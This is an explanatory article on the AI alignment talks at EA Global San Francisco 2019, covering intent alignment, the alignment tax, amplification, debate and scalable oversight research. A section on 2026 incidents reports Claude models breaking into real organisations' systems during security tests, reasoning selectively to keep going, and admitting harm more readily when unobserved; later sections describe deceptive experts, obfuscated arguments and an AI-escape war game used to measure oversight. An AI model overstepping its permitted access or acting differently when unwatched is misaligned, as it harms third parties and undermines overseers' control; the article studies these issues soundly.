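# EA Global San Francisco 2019: the talks on AI alignment, forecasting and policy

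## The conference and its AI talks

EA Global is the conference series of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, organises the series and held two EA Global conferences in 2019, in San Francisco in June and in London in October. At each, some speakers talked about artificial intelligence (AI), which many people in the movement consider one of the gravest risks of the century. Their talks covered alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want, and policy, meaning what governments and AI companies should do about AI.

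The San Francisco meeting ran from Friday 21 to Sunday 23 June 2019 at Bespoke Events in the Westfield Center on Market Street. It had dozens of speakers and more than 500 attendees, according to the EA Newsletter (2019). People had to apply to attend. EA Global (2019) aimed the programme at community members who already had a solid grasp of effective altruism, and promised them an opening reception on Friday evening followed by two full days of talks, workshops and office hours. Speakers could therefore assume that most of the audience had already heard why advanced AI might be dangerous, and go straight to what to do about it.

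CEA filmed talks and put the videos on YouTube. For some, it also published a lightly edited transcript on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Others were available only as video, at least at first. When CEA posted a London talk on AI in China by Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, it had no transcript yet and invited volunteers to help make one. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who spoke in San Francisco, had not reviewed his transcript when it was posted. In a comment, he pointed readers to the annotated slides he had written up shortly after the talk, which he thought he probably endorsed more than what he had said on stage.

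### Artificial intelligence in June 2019

The best-known language system at the time was GPT-2, a program from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version because of fears, which Tse summarised in a talk later that year, that people would use it to impersonate others, write misleading news articles or trick victims into revealing personal information. OpenAI had released two smaller versions to the public by June, and it released the full one in November. GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph but would become incoherent within a page. Nobody relied on it as an assistant, and no general-purpose chatbot was in wide use. Siri and Alexa handled a fairly short list of spoken requests, and ChatGPT was more than three years away. AI's famous successes were in narrow tasks. Programs had beaten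 top professionals at Go and at the video game Dota 2, but the Go program could not play Dota, and neither program could answer questions. Nobody had built AI that outdoes people at most kinds of work, so speakers that June had to reason about it from small experiments and general argument.

Research on the safety of such systems was a small enough field that the July EA Newsletter could cover a good part of the month's output in a few lines. Researchers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, had been at a major machine learning conference with papers on learning people's biases and on attacking trained agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also in Berkeley, had released a paper about optimisers that emerge inside a system during learning without being designed by a programmer. Understanding that last worry, like most of the ideas in the talks, requires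 some knowledge of machine learning.

### Machine learning, training and the training objective

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. A spam filter written this way might contain the line "if the message mentions a lottery prize, move it to the junk folder". In machine learning, the programmer writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and has a computer search for values that make the formula do the job. The formula together with its current numbers is called a model. The full GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters.

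Training is the search for good values. For GPT-2 it went roughly like this. The model receives a stretch of text from the web, say "the cat sat on the", and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The computer then looks up the word that really did come next and works out a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose the word was "mat". If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. If it gave "mat" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Calculus shows, for each parameter, which way a small nudge would lower the penalty, and the computer nudges all the parameters at once. Then it moves on to more text, and repeats this an enormous number of times. (GPT-2 works with fragments of words as well as whole ones, which changes nothing here.)

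In symbols, write θ for the parameters, xₜ for the word at position t, and N for the number of words. The average penalty is

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and each step of training replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes that the calculus supplies, and η is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. In practice the computer estimates the slopes from a small batch of text at a time, since going through the whole collection for every nudge would take far too long.

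L is the training objective, the score that training is meant to improve. The formula contains words that people wrote and the probabilities that the model gave them. It has no term for whether the text is true or useful to the reader. If thousands of web pages repeat a popular misconception, a model that continues the sentence with the misconception will score better than one that continues it with the correction. People who want the system to do more than predict text have to build that into the objective somehow, or hope that training produces it anyway.

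The game-playing programs relied on a second kind of training, called reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For Go, the reward takes one line of code, which gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It is much less clear how to write a reward for good medical advice.

### Which talks took place in San Francisco

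Stuhlmüller, the founder and president of the San Francisco nonprofit Ought, spoke about how to delegate open-ended cognitive work, meaning thinking for which nobody can write down a score in advance. According to the summary that Ought (2019) published with the talk, people at the time knew how to train a machine learning system only where they had a clear measure of success or could easily give feedback on its outputs. One of the summary's two examples, "Should I get this medical procedure?", offers neither. The result may take years to show, and a patient who needs to ask probably can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. The other example was a question about the risks of deploying a particular AI system, where waiting to see what happens is a poor way to grade the answer.

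Stuhlmüller treated this as a problem about incentives. If experts care only about their client's feedback, and the client cannot distinguish a correct answer from a merely convincing one, the experts have no reason to make the effort to be correct. A trained model is in much the same position, because training shapes it toward whatever earns a good score. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), published a few months later, describes how the organisation was designing and testing mechanisms that would still get useful work out of such experts. Ought ran the tests on people, using web apps to structure the experiments and collect data, and planned to gradually replace the human participants with machine learning. Starting with people made sense because no model in 2019 could have played the expert's part in a conversation about surgery.

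One idea Ought was testing was factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into pieces small enough for a worker to handle without seeing the whole. Ought's goal for the first half of 2019 was to run more experiments with several participants at once, until it could gather substantial evidence on whether this was feasible. Stuhlmüller's talk was therefore a progress report on a hypothesis still being tested.

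The talk must have been given in San Francisco. Ought posted the edited version on 1 August 2019 as a talk given at "EA Global 2019", and the London conference did not open until 18 October. The name also rules out the smaller conferences that local groups run with CEA's support, which are called EAGx.

Brian Tse, then a policy affiliate at the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke about where China and the West could cooperate on the risks of AI. It is unclear which of the two conferences he spoke at, because the published transcript doesn't give the city. The talk dates from 2019, since Tse mentions that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 "earlier this year". He also cites the Beijing AI Principles, a Chinese statement of research ethics released in late May 2019, but both conferences took place after that. His argument doesn't depend on which audience heard it.

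The published dates for Paul Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* are misleading. A bibliography entry for Christiano (2020) pairs the name of the conference series with the date 3 April 2020, which implies that he spoke that day. GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for the EA Forum, gives the same date on its *Paul Christiano* page, where it is clearly the day EA Global posted the transcript. Such dates are a weak guide to when anyone spoke. GreaterWrong's listing for October 2019 gives nine conference talks, including Ding's London talk, the identical time of 18:05 UTC on 18 October, the opening day of the London conference. CEA could hardly have filmed, edited and uploaded nine talks by that evening, so somebody probably entered them in bulk and chose the date by hand.

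Better evidence comes from a short forum post by Christiano, paulfchristiano (2019), *AI alignment landscape*, which he published on 13 October 2019 with the slides of "a talk I gave at EA Global 2019". A reader, Eli Tyre, linked to the video in the comments, and Christiano added the link to the post. He wrote in the past tense when EA Global London was still five days away and only one other EA Global had been held that year, so he must have spoken in San Francisco.

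The October post does not give the talk's title, so it could describe a different talk from the one CEA published in April 2020, but the similar contents make this unlikely. Christiano wrote (paulfchristiano) that his talk showed how "intent alignment" fits into the wider job of making AI go well. In a comment below, the researcher Rohin Shah went through the main slide, which separates alignment from competence and from coping with AI's effects on the world, associates alignment with an "alignment tax", and has a box for inner alignment further down. The published talk uses the same distinctions and terms.

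There is firm evidence for two AI talks at the San Francisco conference, and with dozens of speakers on the programme there were very likely others. The two are also more closely connected than their titles suggest. According to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, September 2019), Christiano worked on the safety team at OpenAI, the laboratory that had just held back GPT-2, and sat on Ought's board. He had also put money into Ought. When the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $525,000 grant to the new organisation, it expected this money and a separate grant from Christiano, then one of its technical advisors, to pay for up to three new staff and one to three years of work. Part of that work was to be on amplification, Christiano's proposal for getting trustworthy help from AI on questions too hard for one person to judge.

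The two talks therefore covered the same research programme. Stuhlmüller described a set of experiments within it. Christiano gave an overview meant to show why such experiments mattered, and he began by separating what an AI system is trying to do from how good it is at doing it.

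## Intent alignment and what it costs

The main slide of Christiano's talk was a tree diagram. At the top he put the goal of making AI go well, and each level below split a goal into smaller jobs. The upper levels went like this:

- Make AI intent aligned
  - Pay the alignment tax
  - Reduce the alignment tax
    - Advance algorithms that are easy to align
    - Make existing algorithms alignable
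- Make AI competent
- Cope with the impacts of AI

An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator (the person or organisation using it) wants. Competence is how well a system does whatever it is trying to do, including how well it understands the operator and the world. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. The last branch covers problems that would remain even if every system were competent and intent-aligned, such as mass unemployment or a war between two countries whose AI systems both follow orders. Christiano's research belonged to the alignment branch.

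### What counts as aligned

Christiano had published his definition in April 2018, a year before the talk. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He had in mind something like a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants but sometimes gets it wrong. Christiano counts an assistant who buys apples because he thinks H likes them as aligned, even if H actually prefers oranges. In philosophers' terms, he means the definition *de dicto*, meaning that the assistant aims at "whatever H wants" and the apples are a mistaken guess about what that is. Read *de re*, the definition would require the assistant to aim at the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, so he would fail the test. An assistant who buys oranges because the grocer pays him a commission on them is not aligned, even though H prefers oranges.

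A well-meaning assistant can still make expensive mistakes. Suppose an employer writes "clear my Thursday afternoon", meaning the internal meetings, and the assistant also cancels on a client who was flying in to sign a contract. The firm may lose the contract. Once the employer explains, the assistant will try to win the client back, and will probably ask next time. Christiano's definition also covers the decision whether to ask. An aligned assistant weighs how much the matter means to the employer, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be, though it can get this decision wrong too.

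A more capable assistant with other aims would read the message correctly, keep the client and clear everything else. Suppose this assistant wants to steal from the company, and does excellent work for a year to earn access to its bank accounts. An employer who looks only at results will prefer this assistant to the less capable one until the money is stolen, and greater skill would only let the assistant steal more.

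Christiano has stood by the comparison with employees. In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, the host Daniel Filan asked how an AI with the wrong aims could be so much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano thought the metaphor was "not that bad", and said he might disagree with some other alignment researchers about this. The difference he saw was in how capable AI systems are relative to people. If the systems want paperclips and people want human flourishing, the future will be some compromise between the two, and people may get very little of what they want if the systems are far more competent.

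The definition does not require good values of anyone. A system that tries to help a swindler is intent aligned with the swindler. It need not share the swindler's values either, since a hired hand who works only for wages is also trying to do what the employer wants, at least while the wages continue. Alignment also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano says an aligned system could, for example, mistakenly build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. Alignment in his sense means avoiding a conflict of preferences, so locking a hostile system in a secure box doesn't count. Christiano had earlier used a broader name, "the control problem", which covers such boxes.

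### Why alignment gets a branch of its own

In the talk, Christiano argued that competence might well improve with time, but that alignment was a separate problem that would probably persist as AI grew more sophisticated. In the example of the two assistants, the seller of the one that misreads messages has a reason to fix it, because customers notice its mistakes, and most machine learning research already aims to make systems more capable. These pressures don't correct the motives of the assistant that intends to steal, because its customers are happy with it. Similarly, GPT-2 could keep improving on its training objective without ever trying to help its readers.

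In the discussion that followed his 2018 definition, Christiano made a separate argument that alignment is urgent. It has four steps, and he said each needs its own defence. First, advanced AI built on what people knew in 2018 might well have aims other than its operators'. Second, if it were competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future. Third, people may not reach a better understanding before they can build such a system. Fourth, they may build it anyway.

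Christiano's map persuaded Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* that the major technical problem for long-term safety was getting the motives right. Shah hoped that a well-motivated system would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make it less important that its abilities hold up in unfamiliar situations. For example, an assistant who is bad at booking flights but always asks before paying will waste little more than time. But the motives themselves have to hold up in unfamiliar situations, so Shah thought researchers might still need tools such as formal verification or adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on those. He was also unsure how well the map would fit other kinds of AI. Christiano specified only at the map's fourth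 level that he was mostly thinking about systems that learn, and Shah could imagine powerful systems based on deduction for which another division would work better.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, objected in the 2018 discussion that the scheme moves some urgent problems into the competence branch and makes them look minor. An aligned AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up. Or someone might sincerely ask it for moral arguments and get ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Shah answered that a well-motivated system could easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic steps until they did. Dai replied that helping is much harder than realising one should, and that deciding which steps are irreversible in the sense that matters already takes some knowledge of what people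 value. Shah was less hopeful about defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs, because that probably takes a lot of competence.

Christiano conceded that he should not have written that the problems outside his definition seemed much less urgent, because a definition is a bad way to settle priorities. He did not think alignment was obviously more important than the problems Dai had raised. He still wanted a word for alignment so that people could discuss it separately, a more modest claim that is much easier to defend.

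### Whether a program can "try"

The definition rests on "trying" and "what H wants", and neither has a clear meaning for a computer program. Some critics think this blurs the line between alignment and capability. They argue that people who build a chess program want it to win, so a program that wins more often does more of what its makers want and is both more capable and more aligned. This doesn't follow under Christiano's definition, because a weak chess program may be trying just as hard as a strong one, but that answer still requires an explanation of what it means for a chess program to try.

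Christiano conceded most of this in advance. He called the definition "extremely imprecise" and ruled out the obvious fix of saying that a system is trying to do whatever its training objective rewards. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise their number of descendants. Similarly, a model could do well on its training objective while pursuing something else. He thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying", and considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem. He hoped the loose definition referred to some more precise concept, which might not become clear until research had progressed a good deal.

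This is more a promise than an answer. The promise is reasonable if people can already tell the clear cases apart, as they can with the two assistants, but those assistants are humans whose motives are invented and fully known.

### The Claude incidents of 2026

The same distinction was central to a later real case. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

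Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude's written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. On that reading, Claude was like the assistant who cancelled the client. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew this explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working at the task even when this could do harm.

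The change of mind came largely from experiments. Researchers went back to a point in the record of an incident, edited the evidence the model saw, and ran it again from there. If ignorance explained the behaviour, better evidence should have stopped it, but with Claude Mythos 5 it mostly didn't. When edits made the environment look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model was able to interpret the evidence. It also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

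Claude Opus 4.7 looks more like the bungler. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still called its conduct reckless, because it almost never questioned its assumption about the company. An assistant who wanted to do what the employer wanted would surely have checked before attacking a real company. But under Christiano's definition, an aligned system can misjudge when to ask, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a failure to ask comes from bad judgement or from not caring enough.

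On Christiano's definition, Mythos 5's behaviour is better described as misalignment than as a failure of competence, because the model was trying to finish the exercise, which is different from trying to do what Anthropic wanted. The competence explanation has some merit, since biased reasoning is bad reasoning and a model that weighed evidence properly would have stopped. But a model that was merely poor at weighing evidence should err in both directions, and Mythos 5's errors favoured carrying on with the task. The fresh copies also count against this explanation. In this real case of misalignment, the model resembled an employee so set on finishing the job that they treat every warning sign as a reason to continue. It differed from the thief in the earlier example, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

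The experiments also partly answer the complaint about "trying" by giving the word a practical meaning, which is what a system keeps doing as its information changes. This meaning is still rough, since the attempt to read the model's internal state directly gave weak evidence and behaviour varied between reruns. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack as soon as it worked out that its surroundings were real, which looks like a difference in motive between two equally able systems. But it continued the attack in most reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

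Christiano's prediction about competence and alignment has held up fairly well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that the improvement came from changes to its training tasks, including training aimed at alignment, and it found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. If so, the newer models behave better because people worked on the problem, not just because the models improved in general. Even the 30% is difficult to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was a simulation.

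### Who pays the alignment tax

Aligning an AI system takes money and staff, and the aligned system may perform worse than an unaligned one or reach the market later. The alignment tax includes all of these disadvantages. It can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system, to a level where alignment destroys everything that made the system useful and people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

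An example with invented numbers shows what happens in between. Suppose an unaligned system costs $1 million a year. A hospital group would get $20 million of value from it but expects to lose $15 million a year from the harm it might do to patients and the group's reputation. An insurer would get $3 million of value and expects to lose $0.5 million. A call centre would get $1.3 million and expects to lose $0.05 million, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The aligned system is just as useful and causes none of these losses. The table gives each buyer's net gain in millions of dollars.

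| Buyer | Unaligned system | Aligned, costs 10% more | Aligned, costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 4.0 | 18.9 | 10.0 |
| Insurer | 1.5 | 1.9 | −7.0 |
| Call centre | 0.25 | 0.20 | −8.7 |

With a 10% tax, the hospital group and the insurer buy the aligned system, but the call centre does not, because of a difference of $50,000. If the aligned system costs ten times as much, only the hospital group buys it. In general, a buyer prefers the aligned system when the tax is smaller than the loss the buyer expects to suffer from misalignment, not counting harm to others.

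One of the two responses to this on Christiano's map is to get people to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. In the example, a law that adds $100,000 to the call centre's expected loss is enough to change its choice when the tax is 10%. Such laws achieve less at the higher price, because no fine will make the insurer spend $10 million on a system worth $3 million to it, though a large fine could make it give up on AI.

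The other response is to reduce the tax. If researchers cut the extra cost from $9 million to $0.4 million, the insurer switches without any law. Christiano described two ways to do this. Researchers can advance kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, so that these become the ones everybody uses. Or they can look for a way to transform the algorithms people are going to use anyway into aligned versions that perform just as well. For systems that learn, the second approach involves two problems: outer alignment, which is choosing the right training objective, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue it.

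Shah noticed that policy therefore appears in two places on the map. Some of it helps people pay the alignment tax and some helps society handle the effects of AI, and better coordination often serves both. His example was GPT-2, where worries about publishing the model had led researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release a model. Shah also pointed out that Christiano attached a tax only to alignment. He attributed the lack of a tax under "coping" to limited space on the slide, since he expected coping to take extra work too.

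In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced a delay that was something like this tax. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the essay was a sequel to one from September in which Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. It was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its parameters, or weights, from theft, and no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more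 than a few months apart.

Only part of this is an alignment tax in Christiano's sense, because protecting the weights from theft doesn't change a model's motives. Some readers also doubted that Anthropic was giving up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. A commenter in another thread thought the announcement was more than a delay, because the essay described other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

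Anthropic's six-week hold on one training run probably delays the arrival of dangerous AI only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave a median delay of two to three days, which the group thought was a slight underestimate. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, and that research brings later models closer.

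A different measure from the same essay does better in the model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expected that if Anthropic repeated the wait for every new model while AI was speeding up its own development, AI research would become fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The wait is shorter than the training delay but recurs with each model. Even so, it delays progress by only weeks, because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

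## Training a system to want the right thing

Below the box for making existing algorithms alignable, Christiano's map distinguishes three kinds of algorithm: planning, deduction and learning. He worked out only the learning branch in any detail. It covers systems like GPT-2, and its lower levels look roughly like this:

- Align systems that learn
  - Outer alignment
    - Learn from a teacher (imitation, feedback, inferred preferences)
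    - Go beyond the teacher (extrapolation, corrected preferences, a better teacher)
  - Inner alignment (adversarial training, transparency, verification)

Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people want. GPT-2's objective already fails to do this if people want the truth, because it can reward repeating a popular misconception. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the objective, including in situations unlike its training.

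A system can pass the outer test and fail the inner one. Suppose programmers train a program to escape from mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. This reward matches exactly what they want, but every training maze has a red arrow painted at the exit. Training could produce a program that heads for exits or one that heads for red arrows. Both would make the same moves and earn the same reward in these mazes, so more mazes of the same kind won't distinguish them. If somebody then paints the arrow in a dead end instead, the program that heads for red arrows will skillfully navigate to the dead end and stay there.

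Some researchers reserve the term "inner alignment" for trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Christiano used it for any trained system, including a maze program that has only learned to turn toward red.

### Learning from a teacher

Suppose a phone company wants a model that answers complaints as well as its best employee, Ana. The company can train the model to imitate her old replies word by word, as GPT-2 imitates text from the web. It can also have the model draft replies for Ana to rate, then train it to make highly rated replies more likely. A third option is to have the model infer her preferences. If she gives refunds to loyal customers even when the rules let her refuse, the model might infer that she is trying to keep them and look for other ways to do so. Learning from ratings or inferred preferences usually takes fewer examples than imitation, which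 matters because Ana's time is expensive.

Christiano's own plan relied heavily on feedback. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary he endorsed as reasonable, explains that the AI would choose actions its overseer would rate highly if shown them, so it would not need to learn human values in full detail. Even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they would rate killing or manipulating the user poorly.

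All three methods become less reliable once the model knows more than Ana. A model that imitates her perfectly can only do as well as she does. If the model knows telecoms law and she doesn't, she can't distinguish a correct legal claim from a confident wrong one, and she will rate both highly. Inferring her preferences requires separating her aims from her mistakes, which can't be done from her behaviour alone. Someone who loses a chess game may have played badly or may have lost on purpose. Researchers have to assume something about the errors people make, and if that assumption is wrong, the model will infer the wrong values.

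The map has three ways past this limit. Researchers can hope that good behaviour extrapolates to questions the teacher doesn't understand, but machine learning has a poor record in situations unlike its training. They can try to infer what the teacher would want without her mistakes, which again requires the assumption about errors. Or they can build a better teacher, which is where Christiano put most of his effort. Much of this work is now called scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which people chatted with an unreliable language model while working on difficult tasks. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

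### Amplification

Amplification relies on the fact that a group can often answer a question that none of its members could answer alone. Here the group is one person and many copies of the current AI. One example is the question from Stuhlmüller's talk of whether someone should get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Ben, who is not a doctor, has to answer it for a patient, and his AI can handle only small factual questions.

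1. Ben splits the question. How often does each complication occur in the latest trial? What will glasses cost over ten years? Which complications would bother this patient most?
2. He gives each part to a separate copy of the AI.
3. He combines the answers. The patient drives a taxi at night and the surgery can cause glare, so he recommends glasses.
4. Programmers collect many questions that Ben and the copies have answered in this way, and train a new model to give such answers directly. This step is called distillation.
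5. Ben starts again with copies of the new model. Each can now deal with a whole surgery question, so he can take on something bigger, such as whether a health service should pay for the operation.

If H is the person and A₀ the first model, each round computes

Aₖ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₖ))

If Ben splits each question into ten sub-questions, the model after three rounds replaces a process in which he would have split a question and combined the answers 111 times, with 1,000 small questions at the bottom. Nobody ever does all that work, because each round needs only Ben and ten copies of the model for each training question.

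Imitation is only part of the scheme, although the FAQ says many people think it is the whole scheme. Ben's team also grades the new model. It makes the model explain its answers, checks a random sample very thoroughly, and penalises any deception heavily, much as a tax authority deters fraud without auditing everyone. The new model is supposed to be stronger than one old copy but weaker than the whole team, so that the team can follow its reasoning. The FAQ acknowledges there is no guarantee that a model's explanations match how it reached its answer, and Christiano was working mainly on how to get understandable explanations at all.

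A team of well-meaning copies can also go wrong. In an example from the FAQ, some copies are trying to raise YouTube's revenue and set a subgoal of more views. Other copies, which lack that context, meet the subgoal by counting each view three times. Plain errors look easier to fix by majority vote, but voting helps less when the copies make the same mistake, as copies of one model often will. If the copies erred independently and each were right 80% of the time, a majority vote of eleven would be right about 99% of the time.

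The main objection to amplification is that some tasks may not split into parts that a person can check. A radiologist may see a tumour in a scan without being able to explain how. Ten readers who each know one chapter of a novel may all miss that the narrator is lying. The best reply is that checking can be split up even when the work can't. A mathematician may find a proof in a flash of insight, and others can still check it line by line. The radiologist can't offer an argument to check, but a biopsy eventually shows whether the diagnosis was right, so ordinary training will do. The difficult cases have neither a checkable argument nor a measurable outcome, and nobody knows how many important questions are like that.

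### Ought's experiments with experts

Ought ran experiments on this question, and in 2019 it switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' answers. In the setup Stuhlmüller described, experts care only about their score, and their client can't grade their answers to big questions or the reasoning behind them. But the client can grade answers to some small questions, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on eye surgery discuss. This gives experts a reason to answer the small questions honestly, and the client can use those answers to grade answers to questions one level up. Stuhlmüller called this factored evaluation.

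In the experiments, some participants became the experts by reading a long Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. A judge who had not read the article then had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert had instructions to be accurate and honest, and the other to trick the judge with an answer that any reader of the article would recognise as wrong.

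In the talk's example, the judge sees two plausible answers: the approach had fundamental problems, or it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge asks for the best argument for one over the other. The argument offered is that the television show *MythBusters* proved that a pykrete boat is possible. When the judge asks how strong this argument is, one expert calls it strong and the other offers a claim to refute it. The judge then asks whether the claim is true and whether it would refute the argument. The questions eventually lead to two quotations from the article. One is about pykrete being bulletproof. According to the other, which clearly settles the point, the team built a small boat but doubted that the method would work for an aircraft carrier.

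The gap between judge and expert was small, because anybody could have closed it by reading the article. But the article also gave the researchers the right answer, which they wouldn't have for a real question about surgery. The incentives were also incomplete. Asked by an audience member, Stuhlmüller said that only the deceptive expert received a reward for success, and that Ought relied on the honest one to do the right thing. He hoped for fairly conclusive evidence on limited sets of questions within a year or so. By October, Ought had more than 60 participants, working over 150 hours a week in total.

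### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards whichever AI wins. With invented medical details, Ben's question might go like this:

1. The AI arguing for glasses warns that surgery can cause glare, which is dangerous for a taxi driver who works at night.
2. Its opponent replies that only one patient in 100 in the latest trial still had glare after a year.
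3. The AI arguing for glasses says that the trial left out people with large pupils, and that this patient has large pupils.
4. Its opponent denies that the trial left them out.
5. Ben opens the trial report, reads the list of excluded patients and decides.

Ben had to read only one list because the debate followed a single branch of the question to the bottom, while amplification would have worked through all of them. With ten sub-questions at each of three levels, that means settling one small question instead of 1,000. The AIs should also be honest on the other branches, because an AI that lies on one of them must expect its opponent to steer the debate there. Debate works only if judging an argument is easier than making it, and if telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

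The second condition can fail. Suppose a dishonest AI supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The opposing AI knows there is a mistake but can't point to it, so the judge has no reason to believe the objection. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, offers the 100 subclaims. The other, the estimator, only attaches a probability to each. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. An estimator who has no idea where the mistake is can put 99% on every subclaim. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't reliably find a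 probability to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. (Their first definition of argument stability, the condition described next, contained an error that undermined the main theorem. The version of July 2026 fixes it.)

The new rules also reject some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, a 1% doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The prover can count on winning only with stable arguments, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities barely affect the conclusion. Suppose instead that the conclusion needs any 90 of the 100, as with software whose tests overlap. With the same doubts, one subclaim fails on average, and the chance of more than ten failures is at most one in eleven, however the failures are related. The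 protocol therefore gives up some true answers for safety, which is one form of the alignment tax.

### How well oversight works in experiments

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, usually the weaker model, faces a model that tries to get past it. Besides debate, there was the party game Mafia, a search for hidden faults in computer code, and a war game in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer rated d points below its opponent wins with probability

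p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

They then related each model's rating in a game to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. This let them estimate the overseer's chances against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of three checks that each succeed 80% of the time works only 51% of the time. With the best number of checks, the overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in debates, 13.5% in Mafia games, 10.0% in code searches and 9.4% in war games.

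A judge who guesses at random is right half the time in debate, which makes debate look better than it is compared with the other games. More encouragingly, on a test of common misconceptions in the same data, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Debate bears more directly on outer alignment than the other three games do, because the judge's verdict can serve as a training score. The war game is about containment, which Christiano doesn't count as alignment.

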